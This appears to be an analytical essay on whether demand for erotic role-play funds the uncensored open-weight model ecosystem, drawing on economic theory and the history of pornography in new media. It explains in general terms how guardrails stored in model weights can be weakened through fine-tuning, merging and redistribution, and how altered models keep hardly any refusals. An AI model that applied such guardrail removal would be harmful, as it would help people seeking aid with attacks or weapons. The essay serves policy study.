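# How demand for restricted uses builds the uncensored open-model ecosystem

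## Restricted uses, open-weight models and the claim to be tested

Uncensored open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and that have been altered to seldom or never refuse a request. One explanation for their spread is consumer demand for uses that commercial AI services forbid or limit, above all sexual fiction and explicit role-play (extended dialogue in which a model plays a character). On this account, some of the users these services turn away switch to downloadable models, where they pay for general tools or give hobbyists a reason to build them. These tools retrain, shrink and blend models and weaken their refusals, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can then use them for free. If this explanation is right, rules about erotica affect security; otherwise, relaxing those rules would do little to slow the spread of uncensored models.

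### Three kinds of restricted use

A restricted use is one that major AI services forbid or limit, whether or not it is legal. The claim depends on distinguishing these uses by legal status, which varies widely.

Some restricted uses are lawful. In many countries, explicit fiction about adults, written for an adult reader, breaks no law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, nevertheless bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, bar non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualizes children, but they contain no general ban on erotica for adults. OpenAI instead restricts erotica within ChatGPT. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported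 the announcement and noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already offered more sexually explicit "companions". OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then dropped it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still limited erotic requests, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

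Other uses are contested, meaning that the same request can be legitimate or harmful depending on who makes it. Finding a hole in a company's server is routine work for a tester the company hired but a crime for an intruder. Anthropic permits security research authorized by the system's owner and lets security workers apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme. Its rules require no special precautions for a general explanation of how a disease works, but they do require a qualified person to review a diagnosis or a change of dose before it reaches the patient. Whether a campaign consultant counts as a restricted user depends on the service and the year. OpenAI bars campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic once had a similarly broad prohibition but later revisited it, and its present rules target deception in elections.

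The remaining uses are unlawful, such as making sexual images of children or committing fraud. Both companies ban these uses and report child sexual abuse material to the authorities or to the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic's ban on sexual content involving minors also covers fiction and role-play, where the law varies by country.

According to the claim, people with lawful or contested purposes supply most of the money and effort behind uncensored open models, while the worry is about a smaller number of people with unlawful purposes.

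### From release to laptop

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, the definition used in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Most such models are not fully open source, because the developer does not release the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places models on a scale of access. It starts with models closed to all outsiders, followed by those available only through an app, those that outside programs can send requests to, those that customers can retrain on the company's own servers, and then those that people can download.

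The developer of a closed model can change it, limit access to it, shut it down and monitor how customers use it, according to a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. When people download an open-weight model, its developer has none of these powers over their copies. A hosting site can delete the model's page, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept the files can post them again.

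Guardrails are the refusals that a developer trains into a model. They are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can weaken them. A service can also add filters around a model, but it keeps those on its own servers. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless retraining on common datasets can accidentally erode guardrails.

A model usually goes through several steps between a company's release and a user's laptop, and different people often carry them out. Suppose a company publishes a model with 13 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, which held 3,265,679 of them on 23 November 2026 according to *Spanner* (2026). The later steps start from this release, which is called the base model.

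A hobbyist who wants a better storyteller then fine-tunes it, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand passages of fiction. Full fine-tuning can change all 13 billion numbers and needs expensive hardware. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a cheaper way to a similar end. It leaves each large grid of weights, W, untouched and adds a correction, so that the model computes with

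W + sBA

where B and A are two thin grids and s is a scaling factor. Take a W with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 163,840 numbers, well under one percent as many. Training adjusts only those, and the hobbyist can publish them as a small separate file. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes methods that train an adapter beside a base model already compressed to 4 bits per weight, which brings down the memory needed for training as well as for use.

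A user may like the prose of one fine-tuned model but prefer the reasoning of another. Merging combines the weights of several models into one without new training. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is the average of the corresponding weights in the original models. Wolfe explains in *Model Merging* that this often works because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to have similar weights, and models with weights in between tend to perform well too. A shared base is therefore close to a requirement. The merged model takes no more memory to run than one of the originals.

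It is still too big for most laptops, and here quantization comes in. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model needs

13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 GB

and at 4 bits, or half a byte,

13 billion × 0.5 bytes = 6.5 GB.

The first figure requires an expensive graphics card or a well-equipped workstation. The second fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, although real use takes somewhat more than 6.5 GB because the file also contains scaling data and the conversation takes up memory. A quantized model usually loses some quality because its numbers are rounded. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16.

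Hobbyists favour models that fit their hardware. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. Of all the entries the company collected, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range that laptops and consumer graphics cards handle most readily. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to remain concentrated among well-resourced actors.

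Redistribution means republishing someone else's model, usually quantized, under another account or in another format. The person who quantizes a model is often not the person who made it. In data 10a Labs collected, only 24 percent of those who produced uncensored models also redistributed any. Redistributors have become important well beyond uncensored models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and republish models now shape much of what typical users can run.

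Finally, the user opens a chat program, selects the downloaded file and starts typing. No message has to leave the laptop. The model's developer cannot see the conversation, as Huo Jingnan of National Public Radio points out in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026).

Actual model families branch more than this single line of descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face by parentage. One of its examples, an IBM language model, had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, thirteen were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, and both were fine-tunes, so in this family, at least, people ran the quantized copies but didn't build on them.

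### The claim as five links

The claim that demand for restricted uses builds the uncensored ecosystem, and thereby helps dangerous users, breaks down into five statements:

1. Major AI services bar or limit certain uses.
2. Demand for those uses is large.
3. A substantial part of that demand moves to open-weight models.
4. There it funds or motivates general tools.
5. The tools lower the cost of dangerous misuse.

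The whole claim holds only if all five hold. For example, if people moved to open models but built nothing that others could use, the services' rules would have changed little except where people go for erotica.

Whether services bar a use can mostly be established from their published policies and revision histories, although a product can be stricter than its written rules, as with ChatGPT. Measuring the size of the demand requires usage records, surveys and revenue data. Fortune called the demand for romantic and sexual chatbots clearly large, and OpenAI is unlikely to have announced an adult mode for a trivial market. Neither fact gives a figure for that demand, and role-play's share of use has to be measured from logs.

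Displacement, the movement of users from a service that bars a use to one that allows it, is harder to observe. The best evidence would be a comparison of open-model use before and after a service changed its rules on adult content. But models that run on laptops leave no central record, and WYSU found mostly anecdotes, including X posts by people who said they had made pornography with altered models. Companies that host open models keep records, but these don't cover people who run models at home. A large number of open-model users would not by itself prove displacement, because people also choose these models for privacy, for offline work or to serve languages that the big developers neglect.

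The step from demand to tools is probably the easiest to challenge. Economic theory can show whether such demand could pay for shared tools, and the history of adult content in earlier media can show whether something similar has happened before. Only the case histories of particular tools, together with records of who paid for them, can show that it happened with open models. The test is whether the demand was pivotal, meaning that without it the tool would have appeared much later or not at all. One reason for doubt is that Wolfe traces the averaging of model weights to research in the 1990s, so role-play communities did not supply the idea of merging, though they may have supplied convenient software and many willing testers. Fine-tuning also has many customers with unrestricted uses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions legal drafting and medical note-taking. In addition,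 10a Labs found that the explicit role-play and storytelling programs in its sample used redistributed models but contributed no original ones. That finding covers small software projects, however, and might miss role-play enthusiasts who publish models but no software.

Evidence on dangerous misuse comes from tests of modified models and from recorded incidents. The tests have to measure separately whether a model answers and whether its answer is useful. The Tech Against Terrorism Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark compares closed and open-weight models, and its pilot found hardly any guardrails left on altered open-weight models, according to a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center. This shows that the altered models answer, but not that they have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could help cause serious harm. A small model that never refuses may still know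 too little to provide such help. Even a useful answer matters only to the extent that it increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this increase marginal risk and warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

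## Why demand for barred uses could pay for general tools: the economic theory

Nearly all the cost of software comes before anyone uses it. A program that shrinks models may take months of skilled work, but letting another thousand people download it costs almost nothing. If the people most willing to bear the initial cost want erotica, everyone else gets the program without paying for it, a benefit economists call a spillover. People have long told a similar story about pornography and videotape, and economists have argued for decades about how far demand determines what gets invented more generally.

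### Larger markets attract more invention

According to demand-pull theory, people invent where they expect buyers. The rival view is that inventions grow out of existing knowledge, largely regardless of demand. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, compared the two using about a century of American railway records. Patents rose and fell with railway investment and with share prices, his measure of expected profit. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. If waves of invention had caused the waves of investment, patents should have turned first. They usually turned one to three years later, partly because of delays at the patent office. Schmookler also studied important inventions in railways, farming, paper making and oil refining, and found no obvious sign that scientific discoveries had triggered them, although some depended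 on earlier chemistry.

A good product also creates its own market, so a correlation between sales and invention does not show which caused which. To address this problem, Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the US population. As the baby-boom generation aged, the market for some medicines grew and the market for others shrank, for reasons unrelated to the medicines' quality. Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated how much each age group spent on each category. They held those spending patterns fixed, so that only changes in the population's ages and incomes could alter their measure of market size. They then compared this measure with the drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

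A 1 percent increase in the size of the potential market led to about 6 percent more new drugs, or about 4 percent more excluding generics, which copy existing drugs. The effect looks implausibly large partly because actual spending rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent rise in the potential market. The number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual spending.

Their theoretical model has a feature that matters for software as well. In simplified form,

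rate of new drugs = aY − r, or zero if that is negative

where Y is the total income of the people who need the drug and r is the interest rate. The factor a combines the productivity of research, the improvement over older drugs and the share of income that buyers spend on them. Below a certain market size, nobody does any research at all.

Later work found a weaker effect. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues used newer data and methods in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015) and estimated that a 1 percent larger expected market brings 0.23 percent more innovation, about a quarter of the one-for-one response. They also estimated that it takes $2.5 billion in additional revenue to bring about one new chemical entity. Neither estimate applies to software that a few people can write in a few months, though the direction of the effect probably does.

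The economists Mowery and Rosenberg objected to demand-pull research in general. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, they argued that the studies defined demand too broadly, left out basic research and often examined how inventions spread instead of how they arose. The last objection applies to open models. If many role-play users adopt a tool after its release, they evidently like it, but that isn't evidence of why someone wrote it.

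### A worked example of pivotal demand

The figures in this example are invented. A tool for adapting large models and running them on home computers costs $200,000 to build. Adult role-play users would contribute $250,000, security testers $40,000 and criminals $20,000. Together they offer $310,000, so a developer builds the tool and posts it online, where all three groups can use it. Without the role-play users, the offers total $60,000 and nobody builds it.

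Adult demand is therefore pivotal here. If C is the cost, A the adult money and O everyone else's money, adult demand is pivotal when

O < C ≤ A + O

A large A does not by itself satisfy this condition. In the example, role-play users offer 81 percent of the money whatever the tool costs, but they are pivotal only if it costs more than $60,000 and no more than $310,000.

Now suppose a company opens a lawful outlet for erotica that draws away 80 percent of the role-play users' money. They now offer $50,000, and the total falls to $110,000, which is too little to build the $200,000 tool. If the tool's cost fell to $50,000, the testers and criminals could pay for it between them, and adult demand would no longer be pivotal. If the tool cost $100,000, it would still need adult money, but the remaining $50,000 would be enough to cover the shortfall.

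| Cost of the tool | Do all three groups cover it? ($310,000) | Do they cover it after the outlet opens? ($110,000) | Do testers and criminals cover it alone? ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Yes | No | No |
| $100,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So allowing erotica elsewhere keeps a tool from being funded only if the tool is expensive and the outlet is popular. For the $200,000 tool, the outlet would have to take more than 44 percent of the money spent on adult uses.

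When costs are falling, adult demand affects when the tool gets built rather than whether it does. If the $200,000 cost dropped by 30 percent a year, testers and criminals could afford the tool on their own after about three years and five months. Adult demand would have made it available that much sooner, which is a long time in AI.

Waldfogel (1999) gives a similar example in *Preference Externalities*. A shop needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple shop opens. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, and the apple shop loses half its customers and closes. If a shop could survive on one customer, both would stay open. Role-play users who settle for an open model because commercial services refuse them are like the people who settle for apples.

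Waldfogel's data on 246 American radio markets also suggest that spillover is limited. Places with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners. A larger white population did not add to those stations and may have reduced their number, because the two groups wanted different programmes. By the same reasoning, role-play users help security testers only where both want the same thing. Both can use a program that compresses models, but a model trained on thousands of romantic scenes probably does little for someone probing a company's server.

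Still, work for one market can end up serving another. Acemoglu and Linn mention Viagra, which came out of research on hypertension and angina. People with harmful aims do use uncensored models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classed 25 percent of 1,643 applications that use them as explicitly malicious, but we can't tell from that share whose demand produced the models.

### Free-riding

The example assumes that people pay what the tool is worth to them. In practice, anyone can wait for others to pay and then download it, which economists call free-riding. If every group contributes only half as much, the total falls to $155,000 and nobody builds the $200,000 tool, even though its users value it at far more than it costs. The $50,000 tool can still be funded, but testers and criminals now offer only $30,000 between them, so it again depends on the role-play users, the largest group of payers.

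In the standard model of this problem, from Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, each person either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the good appears only if enough people contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, used the version without refunds to ask what happens as the group grows. There are n people, the good needs k contributors, and it is worth 1 to each person. Contributing costs c. My contribution, from any one person's point of view, makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. When everyone contributes with the same probability p, strictly between zero and one, people are indifferent between paying and not paying if

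(n − 1 choose k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) = c

The left side is the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome. Suppose a good needs two contributors, and contributing costs each person a fifth of what the good is worth to them. At the higher solution for p, a group of four gets the good about 91 percent of the time and a group of ten about 79 percent. In one of Nöldeke and Peña's own examples, the good needs six contributors at the same cost, and nobody contributes in groups of more than 22. It is also an equilibrium at every group size for nobody to contribute, since no one can reach the threshold alone.

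This is a problem for the claim about adult demand. Role-play users can be pivotal as a group even if no single user is, and each has less reason to pay as the group becomes larger and more anonymous. But the model leaves out much of what holds a hobby community together. In the model, people are identical, decide only once and cannot respond to what others did before, as Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge. A company that charges for a role-play service can also exclude people who don't pay, and it may spend some of the revenue on tools it then publishes.

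### Builders who need the tool themselves

Free-riding matters less if a builder wants the tool enough to make it without being paid. In *Lead Users*, the management scholar von Hippel called people lead users if they already have a strong need that will later become general in the market. Role-play enthusiasts fit this description if, before most other users, they wanted long conversations, consistent characters and models that ran at home. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) also describes product development by user firms and individual consumers as frequent, pervasive and important.

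Von Hippel and Georg von Krogh's private-collective model of innovation offers an explanation for why people give away the tools they build. Someone who writes and publishes a tool gets benefits that someone who only downloads it does not: a version that fits the builder's own needs, the skill and enjoyment that come from making it, a reputation, and often corrections from other users. A builder loses little by publishing, particularly one who never planned to sell the tool. The builder can therefore gain more than they give up, even if every other user contributes nothing.

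In the worked example, suppose volunteers donate $150,000 worth of labour. The testers and criminals could then cover the remaining $50,000, so spending on adult uses would no longer be pivotal. Adult demand may still be pivotal, though, if the volunteers did the work because they wanted better role-play. Payment records alone would not show this.

Competition makes sharing less likely. Franke and Shah surveyed four communities of serious sports enthusiasts in which some members had developed their own equipment or techniques. These innovators generally shared their work for free, but they were less willing to do so in the two communities where members competed strongly. Companies competing for role-play customers have a similar reason to keep their best models private. Money spent with such a company might improve its own product without adding to the public tools.

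### Where users go when a service turns them away

This theory depends on a ban moving demand to open models instead of ending it. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI without a supervised alternative drives use into informal channels and towards providers beyond the reach of Western rules. A supervised alternative keeps more of the activity where someone can audit it, although people determined to avoid oversight still leave. However, Gomes is writing about access to models in general, and some of the supporting evidence concerns smuggled computer chips, a case quite different from a chatbot declining to write a sex scene.

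Online pornography is a closer parallel. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require adult sites to verify ages, and Pornhub responded by blocking all users in most of those states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked the browsing of a rotating panel of about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that ignored the law and stayed open. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, about 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law, and 10 ended. The panel does not capture private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, so the split may differ for other users.

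Search data point the same way but can't establish the proportions. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that searches for the main site that complied with the laws fell by 51 percent, while searches for a site that did not comply rose by 48.1 percent. Brown and colleagues note that Google's search figures are normalized, so they show the direction of a change better than the amount of substitution.

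For a chatbot user, coaxing a commercial model past its refusal is like using a private network, and moving to a company with looser rules or to an open model is like changing sites. If role-play users divided as the pornography viewers did, only a fifth of the blocked use would move to another supplier, and open models would get only part of that. At that rate, it would take at least $1.25 million of blocked spending to send $250,000 to open models. Hours spent watching mostly free video are only a rough guide to spending, but the calculation shows why little use can move to other suppliers even when demand for a barred use is heavy.

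Bans reduce total use when the alternatives are hard to find or learn. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. When internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites, and legal viewing did not rise. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 did reduce piracy, and affected users increased their use of paid legal services by 7 to 12 percent. Danaher and colleagues favour the explanation that users who had lost several familiar sites had more trouble finding and learning new ones. The gains may not last. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* mentions a study of one site in which the effect faded, and a later Italian study of more than two dozen sites that supported that finding.

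A ban on erotica by a few leading AI companies resembles the Pirate Bay case, because other outlets remain open. But running a model at home takes more effort than typing in a different web address. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have reduced that effort, which should make displacement more likely. Displacement may also be hard to reverse, because people with a working model on their laptops have already learned to use it. A new lawful outlet could therefore win back fewer users than the ban drove away. Lead users, who have the most demanding needs and are the most likely to build tools, may be the last to return.

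### Other explanations for the same tools

Hobbyists may build these tools because they enjoy the work. Someone who likes making a large program run on a small machine might have compressed language models even if nobody had wanted erotica from them. But someone who did it to get a better role-play partner is part of the adult demand, whether or not any money changed hands. Builders' early messages, test conversations and lists of planned features can help separate these motives. A stronger test comes when a major commercial service starts to allow adult content. If adult demand supports work on the tools, that work should slow as role-play users leave, while people who build for enjoyment should carry on much as before.

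General demand for cheap and private models is probably a more serious rival explanation, at least for compression. In the terms of the example, O may be far more than $60,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some US firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Many customers still pay several times the open-model price, which the paper takes as a sign of high switching costs. Model makers also supply some of the tools' output. Gomes notes that the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, came with official deployment instructions and quantized versions for home use. If general demand is enough, compression should improve just as quickly for models that role-play users ignore, and businesses or privacy-minded users should be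 prominent among a tool's first users and funders. If the claim is right, role-play users should have come first, and other groups should have arrived once the tool worked.

The explanation is less convincing for tools used mainly to get answers that a service refuses, since a firm processing invoices has little need for them. But Gomes also observes that the changes that weaken guardrails take negligible computing power. When C is that small, one motivated person may be enough to produce such a tool, even without demand from a large group.

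Finally, researchers may produce the same tools without any regard to role-play. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied Medicare Part D, the US programme that pays for older people's prescription drugs. The programme changed the market size for different drugs, but they found that market size had no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. Research on basic methods for altering AI models may be similarly insensitive to demand, and averaging model weights does go back to research in the 1990s. Schmookler replied to this sort of argument that existing knowledge can't by itself explain why one possible invention appears quickly, another appears decades later and a third never appears. Publication dates can help test whether a tool depended on role-play demand. It did not if researchers had already released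 software that an ordinary user could run. The case for dependence is stronger if a published method went unused until role-play enthusiasts turned it into working software, while methods of similar age and difficulty that were of no use to them were never implemented.

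## What the history of adult content and new media shows

The claim that pornography spreads new technology is decades older than downloadable language models. The historian Jonathan Coopersmith, of Texas A&M University, made it in the paper "Pornography, Technology and Progress", which American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025) recounts alongside an interview with him. He argues that people who want sexual material will buy a device while it is still expensive. These early buyers help establish a market and build experience with the device, and a much larger mainstream market follows.

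In *Pornography Drives Technology*, Johnson (1996) argued that pornographers had advanced new media from movable type to the internet, so society should treat them as explorers and leave the internet uncensored.

Accounts of adult content's role in new media often mix claims of different strength. The weakest is that adult content gave people an early reason to buy a new device. A stronger claim is that it determined which competing format survived, and the strongest is that it caused inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Even if adult content gave people a strong reason to buy, demand for it was decisive only if manufacturers or shops would have given up or waited without those customers.

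### An early reason to buy

Sexual material has appeared in almost every medium, but it did not help to sell all of them. Tim Harford, in the BBC's *Does pornography still drive the internet?*, notes that early printers sold some titillating books but mainly sold religious ones. Early photography is a better example of sexual material helping a new medium sell. Paris studios sold many erotic photographs as "art studies", and for a time one such photograph cost more than a visit to a prostitute. Cinema is a poor example, because a film needed a large paying audience and far fewer people were comfortable watching pornography in public.

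Privacy seems to explain much of the difference. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, Coopersmith (2000) lists privacy and easier access among the attractions that drew people to video recorders and computers despite their high early prices. Home film offered similar privacy after the Second World War, when 8 mm equipment became affordable. Camera shops quietly began renting out stag films, which, according to a government report on obscenity, spurred people to rent or buy projectors, screens and cameras. American Heritage gives no sales figures for that equipment, so the size of the effect is unclear.

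The best figures are for videotape. According to Coopersmith's paper, explicit tapes reached shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases, and made up more than half of the recorded tapes sold over the next few years. By the mid-1980s their share had dropped below 25 percent. *The Death and Life of the Back Room* (Alilunas, 2010) cites early estimates that adult tapes made up as much as half of all rentals. After the big studios had established themselves, adult tapes still brought in nearly 15 percent of the average shop's profits. These figures measure different things (sales, rentals and profits), but they all fit a pattern of an early peak and a later decline.

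Most owners, though, used their machines mainly to record television. The table below takes Coopersmith's early figure for the adult share as exactly half in 1979. For 1983, it uses the U.S. figure of 14 percent of wholesale volume from Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* and assumes that the same share applies to the number of tapes.

| | 1979 | 1983 |
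|---|---|---|
| Blank cassettes | 10 million | 57 million |
| Recorded cassettes | 2.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Adult share of recorded cassettes | 50% | 14% |
| Adult cassettes | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Adult share of all cassettes, blank or recorded | 10% | 2% |

On these assumptions, the number of adult tapes hardly changed in four years, while the number of other recorded tapes grew about sixfold. That matches Coopersmith's conclusion in 2000 that pornography's importance falls in relative but not absolute terms as a technology matures. Wholesale figures understate viewing, because by 1984 rentals usually made up 80 to 99 percent of a video shop's transactions and one tape could serve many households. Still, *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that three-quarters of American VCR owners in the late 1970s bought no recorded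 tapes of any kind.

Patchen Barss nevertheless argues in *The Erotic Engine* that pornography kept the home video business alive. Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* quotes Barss's point that fewer than one percent of American households owned a video recorder in 1979. Pornography customers paid top prices for machines and tapes, which Barss believes kept the market viable for everyone from manufacturers to local rental shops.

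This is doubtful for the manufacturers. They made about 2.2 million Betamax and VHS machines in 1979, according to Cusumano and colleagues, while American dealers bought about 500,000, according to Waterman's figures. Most of the manufacturers' market was therefore outside the United States, and much of the American demand came from people who wanted to record broadcasts.

Barss's argument is much more convincing for the early tape shops, where adult customers were probably pivotal, than for the machines, where they probably weren't. Video Shack, which Alilunas describes as the first retail video shop in the country, started in 1978 in the lobby of an adult cinema in Manhattan, and hard-core tapes made up much of its early stock. Alilunas also quotes Frederick Wasser, who wrote a history of home video, as saying that X-rated material "created the infrastructure for video distribution". A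 new shop that got half its rentals from adult tapes could hardly have done without them.

Sexual use of online services also peaked early. On Minitel, a French network that preceded the web, between a third and a half of all traffic was sexual in the early years, and the share fell as people found other uses. Traffic is weaker evidence than a purchase because it shows what people did with a terminal, not why they wanted one.

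Harford cites a 1990s study in which five out of six images shared on Usenet, an early internet system of discussion groups, were pornographic. The figure probably comes from Martin Rimm's research at Carnegie Mellon University, which Time magazine covered in 1995. People at the time called it an impetus for the Communications Decency Act, according to Elon University. The figure counts only images and leaves out written messages, so it doesn't measure what share of Usenet, or of the internet, was pornographic.

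### VHS against Betamax

Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, points out that Betamax pornography existed and that Sony could not prevent it, because Sony made the machines and blank tape but did not control what other companies published. This contradicts the best-known account, in which Sony kept pornography off Betamax, JVC allowed it on VHS, and buyers chose VHS for that reason. Hall suspects that the myth grew out of Sony's refusal to copy adult films at its own duplication plants, which was not much of an obstacle because independent plants took the work.

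An adult industry speaker quoted in Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD DVD battle* agreed on this point, claiming credit for the success of home video and saying that adult companies had released films on both formats.

The dates do not fit the story either.

| Year | Events | Betamax share of the two formats' production |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sony launches Betamax, which records for one hour | 100% |
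| 1976 | JVC launches VHS, which records for two hours, and recruits Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi | 61% |
| 1977 | Betamax reaches two hours; the American company RCA agrees to sell four-hour VHS machines; explicit tapes go on sale | 56% |
| 1978 | VHS overtakes Betamax; Hollywood films reach the shops | 40% |
| 1984 | Zenith, the leading American television brand, switches to VHS | 20% |

JVC had most of its important Japanese allies for VHS before explicit tapes went on sale, and RCA had chosen the format by the end of March 1977. Cusumano and colleagues attribute the victory of VHS to these alliances and to the group's manufacturing capacity. JVC supplied finished machines for other companies to sell under their own names, which Sony refused to do. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, then invested heavily in production. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month, 100,000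 of them at Matsushita, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group.

RCA joined the VHS group partly because of recording time. It had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers in 1974 and concluded that a successful machine had to record for at least two hours. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a recorder that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and doubled the recording time to four hours in about two months.

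Sony had removed Betamax's one-hour recording limit by March 1977, though Digital Trends, summarizing Barss, blames that limit for the format's defeat. Betamax's later lag behind its rivals in recording time did more lasting damage. Sony didn't offer more than four hours until 1979, and by then its rivals had given Betamax a reputation for falling short on a basic feature.

The evidence on price and licensing is mixed. Hall argues that Sony kept manufacturing almost entirely to itself, which made Betamax machines more expensive. Cusumano and colleagues found that Toshiba and Sanyo also made Betamax machines, and that the Betamax and VHS groups offered basic models at similar prices. But in 1977 Zenith was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita, and Sony later struggled to match its rivals' cheapest models.

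Recorded films did affect the contest between the two formats later, and Museum.tv calls them the deciding factor. Cusumano and colleagues place most of this effect in the 1980s, when rental shops began to stock whichever format most of their customers owned. They think VHS would probably have won in the long run anyway. By 1983, ordinary cinema films made up 67 percent of the wholesale volume of recorded cassettes, nearly five times the adult share.

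An early lead may also matter less than the story implies. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated alternative histories of the American market and found no point beyond which the leading format was certain to stay ahead. If that is right, a burst of early adult sales could not have settled the contest even if all the tapes had been on VHS.

### Inventions and infrastructure

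The development of the video recorder owed little to pornography. Ampex, a small Californian company, invented it for broadcasters in 1956 and charged more than $50,000. Sony, JVC and Matsushita spent nearly two decades making the machines smaller and cheaper, and Sony's first cassette machine, in 1971, sold mainly to schools and other institutions. All of this happened before explicit tapes reached the shops. RCA pressed Matsushita for enough recording time for football, though manufacturers might also have foreseen adult demand.

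Telephone networks are a better example of the influence of adult demand. Commercial phone sex began in the United States in 1982, after the Federal Communications Commission ended the telephone company's monopoly on recorded messages. Local opposition pushed the business towards long-distance numbers and then international ones. By 1996, an estimated 1.5 percent of all international calls were pornographic, and the business was worth $2 billion a year. Small, poor countries such as Niue and São Tomé charged high tolls for the calls, forwarded them, most often to operators in Toronto, and split the money with the phone-sex companies.

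Niue, an island in the South Pacific, ended up with 10,000 telephone lines, four for every resident. The lawyer Frederick Lane argued in *Obscene Profits* that callers' willingness to pay such rates had directly helped small nations build the networks they needed to attract other kinds of business. This is a plausible case of spillover, and it began when opposition to local services displaced the calls abroad. But the networks used existing technology. Niue's residents also could not have needed four lines each, so much of the new capacity may have been useful only for the calls that paid for it.

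The web offers a closer comparison with AI tools because much of what adult businesses paid for was software. American Heritage credits them with some of the systems that verify online payments and with leading the way in internet videoconferencing. Harford adds video compression and affiliate marketing, in which a website pays others for sending it customers. Playboy invested in digital watermarks to stop people from using its pictures without permission. Coopersmith reports that Virtual Dreams put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into improving its interactive technology.

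Adult businesses clearly spent a lot of money on technology with wider uses, but it is much harder to show that it would have arrived late without them. Any online shop needed a safe way to take payment, and other publishers also had pictures to protect. A company like Virtual Dreams could also have kept its improvements to itself.

The chronology can also be unreliable. Digital Trends claims that adult sites adopted safer payment methods in the mid-1990s, years before Amazon or eBay, but both companies opened for business in 1995. Adult sites may have been some months ahead, but that would be weak evidence that online shopping depended on pornography.

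### Forgotten failures and weak figures

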